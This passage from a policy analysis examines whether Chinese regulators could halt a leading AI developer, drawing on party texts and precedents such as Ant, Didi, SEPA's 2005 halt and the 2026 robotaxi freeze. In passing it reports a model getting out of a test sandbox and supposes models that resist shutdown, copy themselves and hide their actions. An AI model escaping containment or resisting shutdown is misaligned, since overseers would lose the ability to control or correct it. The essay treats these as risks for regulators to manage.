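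Chen's proposals are more helpful. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster progress on laws that cover research and development as well as use. A law covering research and development could apply to a model before its release. If the security ministry ran the monitoring platform, its warnings would also reach decision-makers more directly than CAICT's do.

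### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest words came two months later, in an essay on the challenges of global AI governance that *Qiushi* published on 16 November 2026, in its 22nd issue of the year. The byline is Qing Yuan (青原), with no post or institution. It may be a pen name, since party publications often use one for articles written by a group or approved by an office, but nobody has publicly established who wrote or approved this one.

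Qing Yuan describes four challenges for governments: AI changes too fast, its risks cross borders, poor countries are falling behind, and cultures disagree about ethics. The famous passage comes at the end of the second, after deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan finds it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that this could even threaten human survival.

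An intelligence explosion usually means a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, faster and faster. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take the essay's phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". That reading would allow for a period of rapid progress without a runaway process. The warning changes little, because both readings include goals that diverge from human expectations and a threat to survival.

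In the essay, Qing Yuan calls for faster research into tools that detect risks, trace vulnerabilities and spot deepfakes, and for countries to share them. Qing Yuan also wants safety testing, risk assessment and emergency response to cover every stage of AI development and use. Under these proposals, governments would draw red lines, keep AI under human control and leave industry room to experiment. Rich countries would help poorer ones with computing power and training. International cooperation would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

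This is a strange answer to a threat to human survival. Cooperation on flood warnings may build trust, as Qing Yuan hopes, but it does little about a model that no longer obeys people. Qing Yuan doesn't call for a slowdown, name a body that should decide when a red line has been crossed, or say what should happen next. The request for testing along the whole chain is the most useful part of the essay for a Chinese evaluator, because an official can cite it as a party text when asking to see a model before release.

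Readers disagree about how much the passage means. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The passage is very unlikely to have been an accident, because *Qiushi*'s website ran the section on the four challenges again on 27 November, with the sentence about survival intact. But the party's willingness to print that sentence is still far from requiring a ministry to act on it.

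*Red Flag Manuscripts*, which appears on the same website, had published a quite different view in June. Yang Jianlei insisted that AI is a tool without consciousness or judgement of its own, and listed panic about machines replacing humans among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic mistakes. The party evidently hasn't given its theorists a set position on this.

### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

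Amodei and other Americans called for a slower pace in September 2026. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the appeals as an attempt to hold China back. The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the People's Daily, attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

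Yet the People's Daily had itself published an argument for going slower. It appeared in January 2026 in a conversation about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) between one of the paper's commentators, Peng Fei, and Zeng Yi, the director of Beijing-AISI. China Daily published an English version a month later as *Superintelligence development* (2026). The conversation ends with the advice that it is better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety than to chase quick success and end up in an irreversible situation.

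Who was speaking seems to have mattered more than what they said. Zeng is a Chinese scientist who advises the state, and the conversation placed the greater responsibility on countries with advanced AI, which a Chinese reader could take to mean mainly America. Amodei runs an American company, wants democracies to stay ahead and supports keeping advanced chips from China. A Chinese official could sincerely reject Amodei's plan and still agree with Zeng.

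The hostility could still get in the way of a domestic halt. If the CAC publicly stopped a DeepSeek model because it might escape human control, foreign newspapers would report that Beijing had accepted Anthropic's argument. That would embarrass officials who had spent the autumn calling the argument fearmongering, so they would have good reason to act quietly or to give another explanation, such as a data security problem.

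Chinese executives have offered a different objection, that their models aren't yet good enough to be dangerous. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were discussing. He said developers in China "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted that some balance was necessary, according to a Reuters report that Thorbecke cites.

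Xu's argument for hurrying towards a danger in order to feel it is partly right. People do take risks more seriously once they have seen them, and a company that is behind can watch what goes wrong for the leader. But the gap is only three to eight months, so a Chinese developer that waits to feel a risk has very little time to build a response, and a state that has to consult several ministries has even less.

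Some of the risks have also appeared in Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British AI Security Institute test sandbox in August, The Straits Times reported. A recent DeepSeek paper, with Liang Wenfeng among its authors, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. If an evaluator found that a DeepSeek agent had gone outside its limits, the company could hardly argue that only American models do this.

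Brian Tse has described the Chinese AI community as less interested than the American one in recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves) and more interested in practical uses. His description may be going out of date. In November jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Companies that say this openly don't seem to expect officials to object.

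### Worry, diplomacy or control

On one reading, the leadership is worried and will act. Xi has raised the risks with the Politburo as well as with foreigners, the Central Committee has ordered a supervision system, and the warnings have become more explicit each year. Scientists help to explain this trend. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that researchers' ideas, and not only Xi's, shape Chinese policy. A worried scientist with good connections could therefore push the leadership further.

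Party leaders' worry about safety has produced few commitments, though. If they expected to stop a company, they would need someone to tell them when, and they have not given any tester that job. According to The Straits Times, China also has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic wants.

A more cynical reading is that the talk is mainly diplomatic. China wants to lead global AI governance and to look responsible beside America, whose policy keeps changing. Xi spoke about human control at an international conference. *Qiushi* published its warning in an essay about global governance, three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. China also wants support from developing countries, and Qing Yuan writes more about their needs than about the threat to survival.

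This doesn't explain why the party would discuss AI risks at a closed Politburo session or in a magazine for Chinese internet officials. But it is somewhat persuasive for the most extreme dangers. An essay about foreign cooperation mentions the threat to human survival, while Chen's essay for the people who would have to enforce a halt at home does not. TC260 does include risks to human survival in its framework, though it also released the framework in English. An evaluator who appealed to the leadership's concern about extinction would be relying on the part of the party's message with the least domestic backing.

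Most of the evidence fits the reading that the party takes safety to mean staying in control and catching up. This reading explains the order of Chen's list, the place of foreign export controls on it, and the June 2026 People's Daily article that described AI as a key variable in national security. It also fits a saying that the Carnegie Endowment reports is common in party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Anyone who believes that will see halting a developer as a danger, and will want to know why letting the developer continue would be more dangerous.

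Such a party could still halt a developer. Because it cares above all about control, it has a strong reason to fear a model that nobody can control. An AI system that copies itself to other machines, ignores instructions and hides what it is doing resembles an illegal organisation, which Chinese security officials have always taken seriously. The same leaders might worry much less about a model that is excellent at biology but obeys perfectly.

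So the wording of a finding could matter nearly as much as its content. Suppose CAICT discovers that a new Qwen model resists shutdown. A report that cites research on misaligned goals and possible human extinction would sound like Anthropic, and a vice-minister could dismiss it as foreign fearmongering. The testers could instead describe the same model in Chen's terms, by reporting that it had disobeyed its operators, could enter the power grid and would be in the hands of hostile forces within a day of its release. They could put Xi's sentence about human control at the top. That report would have a real chance of reaching someone who could stop Alibaba, and the testers would not have to exaggerate anything.

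## Earlier cases in which the state stopped favoured firms or industries

Chinese authorities have stopped favoured companies and industries several times, sometimes within days, but rarely because a technical body had found a danger. More often, the country's leaders had turned against the company or an accident had happened. The cases below differ in who raised the concern, who decided, what stopped, how long it lasted and what it cost. They also differ in what happened to the regulator afterwards, which would matter to any official considering halting DeepSeek.

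### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

In the autumn of 2020 Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment app Alipay, was preparing the largest share sale in history. Fortune (2020) put it at $37 billion and noted that Ant had chosen not to list on American stock markets at a time when Beijing wanted technological self-sufficiency. The sale would also have been a landmark for the STAR Market, Shanghai's new exchange for technology companies, which Axios' *How we got here* (2020) describes as Xi's own project.

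On 24 October Ant's founder, Jack Ma, attacked China's financial regulators and banks in a speech in Shanghai. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma, and the authorities published strict draft rules for online lending. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites one article from each of two sets of listing rules. According to *Ant Group's IPO suspended* (Shi, 2020), the official reason was that Ant might no longer meet the requirements after a change in the supervision of financial technology, a change the regulators themselves had announced.

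Ant's lending gave good grounds for concern. The company had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only around 2 percent of its lending on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. But Ant had filed its prospectus in August, and the securities regulator had approved the Shanghai listing on 21 October, three days before Ma's speech. The riskiness of the loans therefore doesn't explain why the sale stopped when it did.

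The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi personally decided to stop the sale after the speech, according to a Reuters summary carried by NDTV. Na points out in *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun* that it is unclear who first proposed this. A worried regulator may have suggested it, but the regulators had let the sale go ahead until Ma offended the leadership.

Ant lost its share sale, but Alipay kept working throughout. The authorities closed the case in July 2023 with a fine of about 7.1 billion yuan. By then Ant valued itself at about a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. Pan Gongsheng, the central banker who had explained Ant's restructuring to the public, became the bank's governor that month.

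China's market regulator fined Alibaba but let its shopping sites stay open. In December 2020 the Politburo promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", and within two weeks the regulator opened an antitrust investigation into the company. Rivals had complained for years that Alibaba made merchants choose between its shopping sites and theirs. In April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, and told it to end the practice. Alibaba's shares rose on the next day of trading because investors had feared a harsher penalty. Later that year the government raised the rank of the antitrust office.

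A penalty like this disciplines the company but leaves its product alone. If a Qwen model were dangerous, leaders might be tempted to impose one, but it would do nothing about the danger unless it also made Alibaba withdraw the model.

The Didi case is more relevant because the CAC ran it. Didi is the ride-hailing company that pushed Uber out of China in 2016. It listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion, although the CAC had reportedly urged it to wait. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, though people who already had the app could still call a car.

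The CAC published its findings more than a year later, in July 2022. It listed 16 violations, most of them about collecting too much personal data, and fined Didi just over 8 billion yuan. By then Didi had left the New York exchange, and its shares had fallen more than four-fifths from their original price. The company could register new users again from January 2023, a year and a half after the CAC stopped it from doing so.

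The CAC can act against a national champion within days, before it has finished collecting evidence, which is an encouraging precedent for an evaluator with an alarming but incomplete test result. However, the CAC already had a political reason to act, because Didi had apparently ignored its advice and exposed itself to American regulators. It is not publicly known whether the CAC asked Xi first, but it is the office of Xi's own commission, so it would have been odd not to ask.

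The halt also caused passengers little trouble, because Meituan, the food-delivery company, soon relaunched its ride-hailing app and other rivals expanded. The CAC gained power after the affair. From February 2022, internet platforms with data on more than a million users had to undergo its review before they could list abroad.

### One games regulator, two outcomes

The National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses every video game sold in China, approved no new games from late July 2021 to April 2022. It published no order and gave no explanation, and companies such as Tencent and NetEase waited. A state newspaper had called games "spiritual opium", and the government was limiting how long children could play, so the regulator had little to fear from being strict.

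It tried again on 22 December 2023, in a weaker economy. Its draft rules would have banned rewards for daily logins and first-time spending, and required spending limits. Tencent's shares fell by about 12 percent that day and NetEase's by about a quarter. Together they lost around $80 billion in value.

The regulator quickly retreated. It promised to listen to the industry, and three days after publishing the draft it approved 105 new games. In early January 2024 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Feng Shixin had lost his post as head of the publishing bureau of the party's propaganda department, where he oversaw the regulator. His removal is likely but not established, and the government never publicly confirmed it or linked it to the rules. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website later that month.

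The draft restricted how games make money and never took effect, so it was not a halt, but it is still a discouraging precedent for officials who might order one. Alibaba is publicly traded, and if the CAC blocked its best model, investors would know within minutes. DeepSeek has no public shares, but halting its models could still lower the share prices of companies that depend on them. An official who remembered Feng would want approval from someone very senior before announcing a halt, and would probably prefer not to announce it at all.

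### The environment agency and the Three Gorges company

The closest precedent for an evaluator stopping a favoured company dates from 18 January 2005, when the State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA) ordered 30 large construction projects to stop because they had started without an approved environmental impact assessment. China Daily's *VIII. Environmental Impact Assessment* (2006) gives their total value as 117.94 billion yuan. Most of the projects were power stations, which China badly needed, and three belonged to the company building the Three Gorges Dam.

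SEPA's power to stop projects came from an environmental assessment law that had taken effect in September 2003, and the agency had never used that power before. The Christian Science Monitor's *China enforcing green laws, suddenly* describes the agency as long considered a mere showpiece. According to China Digital Times, the Three Gorges company had the same formal rank as SEPA, which gave the company some reason to think it could ignore the order.

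At first it did. The dispute went through these stages:

- By 24 January, 22 of the projects had stopped. The other eight, including the Three Gorges company's three, carried on, according to China Daily (2005).
- On 26 January SEPA and the NDRC issued a joint notice on protecting the environment during dam construction.
- On 27 January a Hong Kong newspaper quoted company officials who justified carrying on by saying that the NDRC supported them. This comes from CECC's *State Environmental Protection Agency Shuts Down 30 Construction Projects* (2005), a note by a US government commission that follows Chinese law.
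- By 2 February all 30 projects had stopped. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the Three Gorges company gave way to an edict from the State Council.
- By 20 February SEPA had cleared 26 of the 30 to resume, according to AFP's *China approves projects suspended a month ago for failing green criteria* (2005).
- In April SEPA cleared an underground power station at the Three Gorges Dam, as reported in Xinhua's *Three Gorges Project given go-ahead for construction* (2005).
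- On 26 December work resumed on the largest project, the Xiluodu dam on the upper Yangtze, according to Probe International's *Hydropower station construction recommences, sending mixed political messages* (2008).

SEPA's order alone stopped 22 projects. The most powerful developer stopped only after the NDRC had sided with SEPA and the cabinet had intervened. If the CAC ordered Alibaba to shelve a model and Alibaba replied that the NDRC wanted it released, the dispute could follow the same course. The 2005 dispute took about two weeks, longer than Moonshot planned to wait before publishing Kimi K3's weights.

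The fines SEPA could threaten were too small to deter anyone. CECC's note puts them at 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. The Xiluodu dam alone was a project of more than 44 billion yuan, so the largest fine would have been about 1/220,000 of its cost. Officials in charge of the projects also faced possible disciplinary action, which may have worried them more.

#### Why the leaders backed SEPA

SEPA's officials had a good relationship with the premier, Wen Jiabao, who reportedly supported the halt. The economy was also overheating, and the government wanted less investment in power stations. According to a Chinese newspaper editorial cited by The Christian Science Monitor, the government let SEPA enforce the law partly to cool the power sector, and AFP noted that the halt came as the government was trying to rein in growth. SEPA also halted six aluminium projects that May, and CECC's *State Environmental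 Protection Administration Halts Six Aluminum Projects* (2005) suggested that energy shortages and a wish to limit some kinds of development might have played a part. Probe International reports that overseas observers saw a power struggle with officials close to a former premier, Li Peng, but the evidence for this is thin, and the economic motive explains the halt well enough.

SEPA may have been sincere, but it chose a moment when enforcing environmental law also served another of the leaders' goals. An AI evaluator might get a similar opportunity if, for example, planners had decided that too many companies were using scarce chips to train near-identical models. The same test result would be less likely to stop a developer in a year when the leaders wanted every model they could get.

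SEPA also had an easy case to prove, because it only had to show that the builder lacked an approved document, not that a dam would poison a river or cause a landslide. An evaluator who says that a DeepSeek model is too good at hacking has to win a technical argument with some of China's best engineers. If the law required every developer to have an approved test report before release, an official could stop a model because the report was missing, and the developer's supporters would find that much harder to dispute.

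A rule like this can also become a formality. SEPA said the 26 projects it cleared in February had passed their assessments, but a month is very little time to study the effects of 26 large projects and change the plans. Many of the builders had probably done most of the work before the halt. *Environmental Champion Pan Yue Could be China's New Minister of Environmental Protection*, from the American environmental group NRDC, says the 30 projects resumed after small fines. Xinhua reported that most had first made "essential adjustments", but did not describe them.

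Local officials could also undo a halt. The Christian Science Monitor, citing a Chinese newspaper, describes a chromium factory in the western province of Qinghai that was dumping toxins into rivers. The authorities ordered it to close in May 2004, but new facilities started up on the site in July with the approval of the director of the local environmental protection bureau.

#### What happened to Pan Yue

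Pan Yue, a deputy director of SEPA, led the campaign and became famous for it. According to NRDC, by 2008 the party had taken away Pan's job as spokesman and power to block projects because of Pan's public criticism of powerful state interests. Gan, in *Crusading Chinese official who took on polluters returns to oversee industry eco-reviews*, also links the setback to the campaign against polluters. The Diplomat (2015) dates the setback to 2009 and calls the reasons unknown, with guesses ranging from politics to illness. A summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links the setback to the government's efforts to revive a faltering economy with consumer incentives and industrial investment.

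These explanations are largely compatible. In 2005, with the economy overheating, it suited the leaders to have an official who blocked power stations. After the 2008 financial crisis, they wanted to build as much as possible, and Pan had become a nuisance to them.

Pan regained charge of environmental assessments in 2015. According to Dialogue Earth, Pan's next post was at full ministerial rank, though outside environmental policy. Even so, being sidelined for seven years would put off most ambitious officials.

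### New nuclear plants after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Five days later China's State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants, including projects on which preliminary work had already begun. It also ordered safety inspections of every reactor that was operating or under construction. At the time China was building more reactors than any other country, and nuclear power was a national priority backed by some of its largest state-owned companies.

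Two months earlier, in January 2011, the State Council's own research office had warned that provinces and companies were too eager to build, and that the expansion could strain quality control and the nuclear safety regulator, which needed many more staff. The State Council did not stop approvals until March, when people around the world were watching the Fukushima reactor buildings explode on television.

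This is probably the most troubling of these cases for AI. The research office was close to China's leaders, its argument was sensible, and it asked for much less than a halt. CAICT is further from the leadership than that office was, and its testers might be reporting a danger nobody has seen. But the accident did not have to happen in China, or to a Chinese company, to have an effect. A disaster caused by an American model might persuade China's leaders to stop a Chinese model, especially one with similar abilities.

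The halt was serious. Inspectors spent about nine months checking the plants and required better protection against floods and earthquakes at some of them. The safety regulator also received more staff. The State Council did not resume approvals until October 2012, about 19 months after it had stopped them. For the next few years it allowed only coastal plants, and inland projects were still on hold a decade later. China had planned for 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 but ended that year with about 51. The halt contributed to the shortfall, as did later delays.

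But the State Council let the operating reactors keep running and builders continue work on more than two dozen others. If the leaders had treated AI the same way, companies could have kept every existing model and finished the ones already in training, and only new training runs would have had to wait.

### The robotaxi freeze of 2026

The most recent case involves Baidu, which makes both AI models and driverless taxis. In 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu for self-driving cars and Alibaba for city brains. Baidu's driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, became the largest in China, and Wuhan was its biggest site.

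On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads. Several other cars rear-ended them, and some passengers waited nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police got them out, according to a commentary on ifeng. The police said nobody was hurt and blamed a system fault. According to the commentary, the fault came from a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped the cars where they were.

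Baidu's customer service confirmed the next day that the company had suspended the service throughout Wuhan. On 14 April the three ministries responsible for industry, policing and transport ordered a national campaign of self-inspection and rectification, according to CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that regulators had also stopped issuing licences for cars that need no human driver. According to the report, carried by The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities, but existing services outside Wuhan continued.

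The service in Wuhan certainly stopped, but it is unclear whether the city ordered this or Baidu suspended the service itself. The national freeze is a little less certain. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, the official account of the April meeting does not mention a freeze, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) repeated the news without adding a source. But in July Bloomberg gave a detailed account of how the freeze had ended, and its reporting is reliable enough to use here.

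According to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), regulators finished reviewing the industry in late June and then began issuing permits again, city by city, after a freeze of about three months. One of the first new permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

Baidu waited longer to restart service in Wuhan. ifeng reported that residents saw its cars on the roads again in July, some with safety drivers, and that passengers could order them in three districts by 3 August. FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site, described a cautious restart that avoided the busy city centre. In one of the districts, users could place an order but waited a long time without a car accepting it.

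No top leader is known to have ordered any of this. If the reports are right, ordinary ministries stopped the growth of a favoured industry on safety grounds while Chinese companies were competing with Waymo, the American robotaxi company. This is the best evidence in the record that a halt does not always need Xi. Officials could also stop an unproven technology without settling what had gone wrong, since the freeze began before anyone had published a cause.

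An accident set off the 2026 freeze, however, and everyone in Wuhan could see the cars, so no tester had to persuade a minister that they might stop. Bloomberg reports that regulators had also held back permits for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested against Baidu's cars for fear that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Officials imposed that earlier freeze to calm public anger, and it had little to do with safety. Worry about public anger may have partly influenced them in 2026 too.

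Regulators used the pause to improve a rule. ifeng reported that drafting of a compulsory national safety standard finished on 16 June, during the freeze. The standard requires a self-driving system to handle a lost connection safely without relying on remote help. A company can build a car to meet that requirement, and an inspector can check it. If TC260 could write an equally clear requirement for AI models, such as that a model must stop when its operator tells it to, an evaluator could test models against it.

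Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation, but the cause remained officially secret, and by early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs. By October the industry ministry was again talking mainly about expansion. Xinhua reported that Xin Guobin, the vice-minister, promised to widen the use of connected and self-driving cars in a "steady and orderly" way while maintaining a minimum standard of safety.

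### What set off each halt

The table compares the seven main cases, two of which did not involve a halt.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Who decided | What stopped | Main cost | Regulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power projects, 2005 | SEPA | SEPA, then the State Council | Construction, for one to eleven months | Delays and small fines | Pan Yue sidelined from about 2008 |
| Nuclear plants, 2011 | The research office, then everyone after Fukushima | State Council | New approvals, for 19 months | A missed target for 2020 | More staff |
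| Ant, 2020 | Financial regulators | Reportedly Xi | A share sale, for years | About three-quarters of its expected value | More power |
| Alibaba, 2021 | Rivals and merchants | Market regulator, after a signal from the Politburo | One sales practice | 18.2 billion yuan | Higher rank |
| Didi, 2021 | CAC | CAC, perhaps with approval from above | New users, for 18 months | 8 billion yuan and its New York listing | More power |
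| Game rules, 2023 | Games regulator | Unknown | Nothing | About $80 billion in share value | Senior official reportedly removed |
| Robotaxis, 2026 | Police and passengers in Wuhan | Reportedly three ministries | New permits for about three months, Baidu in Wuhan for about four | Lost growth and idle cars | No known change |

The 2005 case is the only one in which a technical agency's own finding clearly triggered a halt, and the finding was that paperwork was missing. Didi is the next closest case, because the CAC had concerns before the listing. In the nuclear and robotaxi cases, the authorities acted after an accident. Regulators had reasonable concerns about Ant and Alibaba, but the state largely left the companies alone until the leadership had turned against them.

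How well regulators' careers went depended on whether the leaders wanted what they were doing. Seven cases are too few to prove much, and careers rise and fall for many reasons. But Chinese officials know these cases, and a cautious one would conclude that it is safer to halt a company after the leaders have lost patience with it than to be the first to complain.

The authorities also found it easier to block a company's next step than to withdraw something people already used. They stopped new shares, new users, new reactors and new permits, while Alipay, Didi's existing app and the operating reactors all kept running. Baidu's service in Wuhan is the main exception. This pattern is fairly favourable for an evaluator, because releasing a new model is also a next step. If the CAC refused to register a new Qwen model, Alibaba's customers would still have the old one, and few would miss a model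 they had never tried. The pattern is less helpful if the danger lies in a model that the company's own engineers already use every day.

AI differs from these cases, mostly in ways that make a halt harder. Few of the companies were racing a foreign rival when the state stopped them. No American payment company was about to take Ant's customers in China, and a dam on the Yangtze keeps its value even if another country finishes one first. Robotaxis are the exception, and there the national freeze lasted only about three months and left most existing services running. If American developers kept going, a three-month stop for every Chinese AI developer would add roughly three months to China's lag of three to eight months. Stopping a single developer would harm the country much less, as was the case with Didi.

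Delay also matters more in AI. When work on Xiluodu resumed at the end of 2005, its builders expected to finish in 2015, according to China Daily (2006), so the eleven-month pause was short compared with the dam's construction time. An AI model held back for eleven months would be out of date before anyone used it. Its developer would therefore fight the same delay much harder, and officials would be under more pressure to end it early.

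The record is also incomplete, and probably makes the regulators look more effective than they are. Outsiders learn of a halt when its effects are visible, such as when a share sale collapses or taxis disappear from the streets. If a testing institute warned a ministry about a favoured company and the ministry did nothing, the report would most likely still be unpublished.

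## How regulators have treated AI developers so far

Since 2023, Chinese regulators have acted against thousands of AI products, publicly penalised ByteDance and reportedly questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. There is no public case of a regulator stopping a developer because its model was dangerously capable or hard to control. The table sorts the main actions by reason and severity.

| Date | Target | Ground | Depth |
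|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 onwards | New public chatbots | Mainly content | Some launches delayed, some filings refused at first |
| April–June 2025 | More than 3,500 AI products | Content, labelling | Corrections and removals |
| May 2025 | 35 apps, including Zhipu's and Moonshot's | Data | Public criticism |
| April 2026 | Three ByteDance apps | Labelling | Warnings and rectification |
| April–July 2026 | More than 14,000 AI products | Content, labelling, missing filings | Various penalties, including removal |
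| July 2026 | Alibaba's and ByteDance's persona chatbots | Rules on human-like services | Feature removed, by the companies |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Data | Questioning, no known penalty |
| October 2026 | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | Export, national security | Registration before export |
| No known case | Any developer | Frontier risk | None |

None of these actions is known to have stopped a model in training.

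### Filings, refusals and delays

A public chatbot can't launch without a filing, so filing is the easiest point at which to stop a new model. The CAC (国家网信办) publishes its count every two months. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and features had completed a simpler registration with local offices, which is enough for a product that runs on an already filed model. The count of filings was 988 at the end of June, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so the CAC has been completing about two a day.

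The CAC can handle many filings at once, so a pace of two a day doesn't show how long each one takes. But properly testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks can take a team of specialists weeks. At that pace, the CAC could do such testing only for a few of the most capable models, and it has not announced that it is picking out models this way.

The CAC lists only the services that pass, so refusals become public only when someone involved talks to a journalist. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed on its first attempt. Officials gave no clear reason, so the staff asked other companies what might be wrong. The model passed on its second attempt, after a process that lasted months.

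Large companies have had to wait too. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up AI features that Alibaba had developed with Apple for iPhones in China, because of the trade conflict with the United States. If the report is right, the CAC delayed a favoured developer's product without finding any fault in it or publishing an order. An official worried about a dangerous Qwen model could delay it in the same way. However, these cases concerned politics or content, and no test of dangerous capabilities is known to have played a part in any of them.

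### Campaigns against content and missing labels

Most of the large numbers in the table come from campaigns, and most of the products involved were small. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) describes a drive against face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content. Officials acted against more than 3,500 products, including web apps and mini-programs that run inside other apps, removed more than 960,000 items of content and closed about 3,700 accounts. TechNode (2025) reported that Shanghai alone took down about 2,700 AI agents by mid-June. If the two counts used the same definitions, agents in Shanghai made up about three-quarters of the national total. Such agents were evidently much easier to remove than a leading company's chatbot.

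Regulators have also often targeted AI users. In February, TechNode (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts for publishing unlabelled AI-generated material, including invented news stories and impersonations of public figures.

In April 2026 the CAC named and penalised three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to TechNode. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules. It told local offices to summon the company for talks, order corrections, issue warnings and hold the responsible staff to account. A CAC official said there was no room for compromise, but TechNode does not mention any of the apps being suspended.

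ByteDance is one of China's most valuable technology companies, so the CAC is willing to embarrass a major AI developer. An inspector can easily prove that a label is missing by opening the app and generating a video, much as the environment agency in 2005 only had to check whether a dam had an approved assessment. ByteDance could correct the fault with a software update, and nobody had to argue about how dangerous its models were.

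### What the CAC said about five developers

Later in April 2026 the CAC began a broader campaign that covered the models themselves. It planned to examine whether large models had completed their filings, how companies reviewed safety, and whether the training data was secure. The first-phase results came out on 6 July. According to the CAC's notice, which Xinhua republished, the campaign led to action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and the removal of nine open-source datasets.

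The CAC also named five leading companies in the notice, as examples of platforms that had tightened their controls:

- Huawei added a check to its app store, where reviewers now look for an AI app's filing and its content labels.
- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints, to identify illegal content more accurately.
- Zhipu built a model that reviews several kinds of media and cross-checks long conversations in which the user's intention changes along the way.
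- MiniMax, which appears under its Chinese name Xiyu, identifies and blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI.
- DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies when it collects and prepares training data, so that malicious samples can't secretly manipulate its models.

The notice mentions no order or penalty against any of the five, though the CAC may have been stricter in private. The CAC says its office in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, organised targeted rectification covering content screening by models, training data safety and deliberate contamination of that data, but it doesn't name the companies that had to take part. DeepSeek's new check deals with the same kind of contamination, so it could have begun as an order that the CAC later described as good conduct.

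Two of the measures come close to addressing frontier risk. MiniMax's deals with cyberattacks, and Zhipu's might catch someone who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps. But both work by monitoring users, and neither tests how well the model can write a virus.

The CAC then shifted its focus, announcing that the second phase would deal with false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online commenters. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, reports 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps removed or penalised, which seem to be the results of this phase. The first phase had dealt with about 26,000 accounts. The categories may differ, but the CAC seems to have gone after more users and fewer products as the campaign went on. An evaluator who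 discovered a dangerous model in May 2026 would have found the CAC already asking about models, but by August the CAC would also have been occupied with a drive against fake news.

### Chatbots that imitate people

Favoured developers carried out their most visible withdrawal themselves, after a new rule. China has tended to write separate rules for each use of AI. The law firm Han Kun traces these rules from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms to 2026 measures on human-like interactive services. The 2026 measures cover chatbots that simulate a personality and form an emotional relationship with the user.

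The CAC's draft rules of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous chat, and to bring in a human when a user talked about suicide. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use an AI companion. Providers of services with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 monthly users, would have had to carry out a security assessment.

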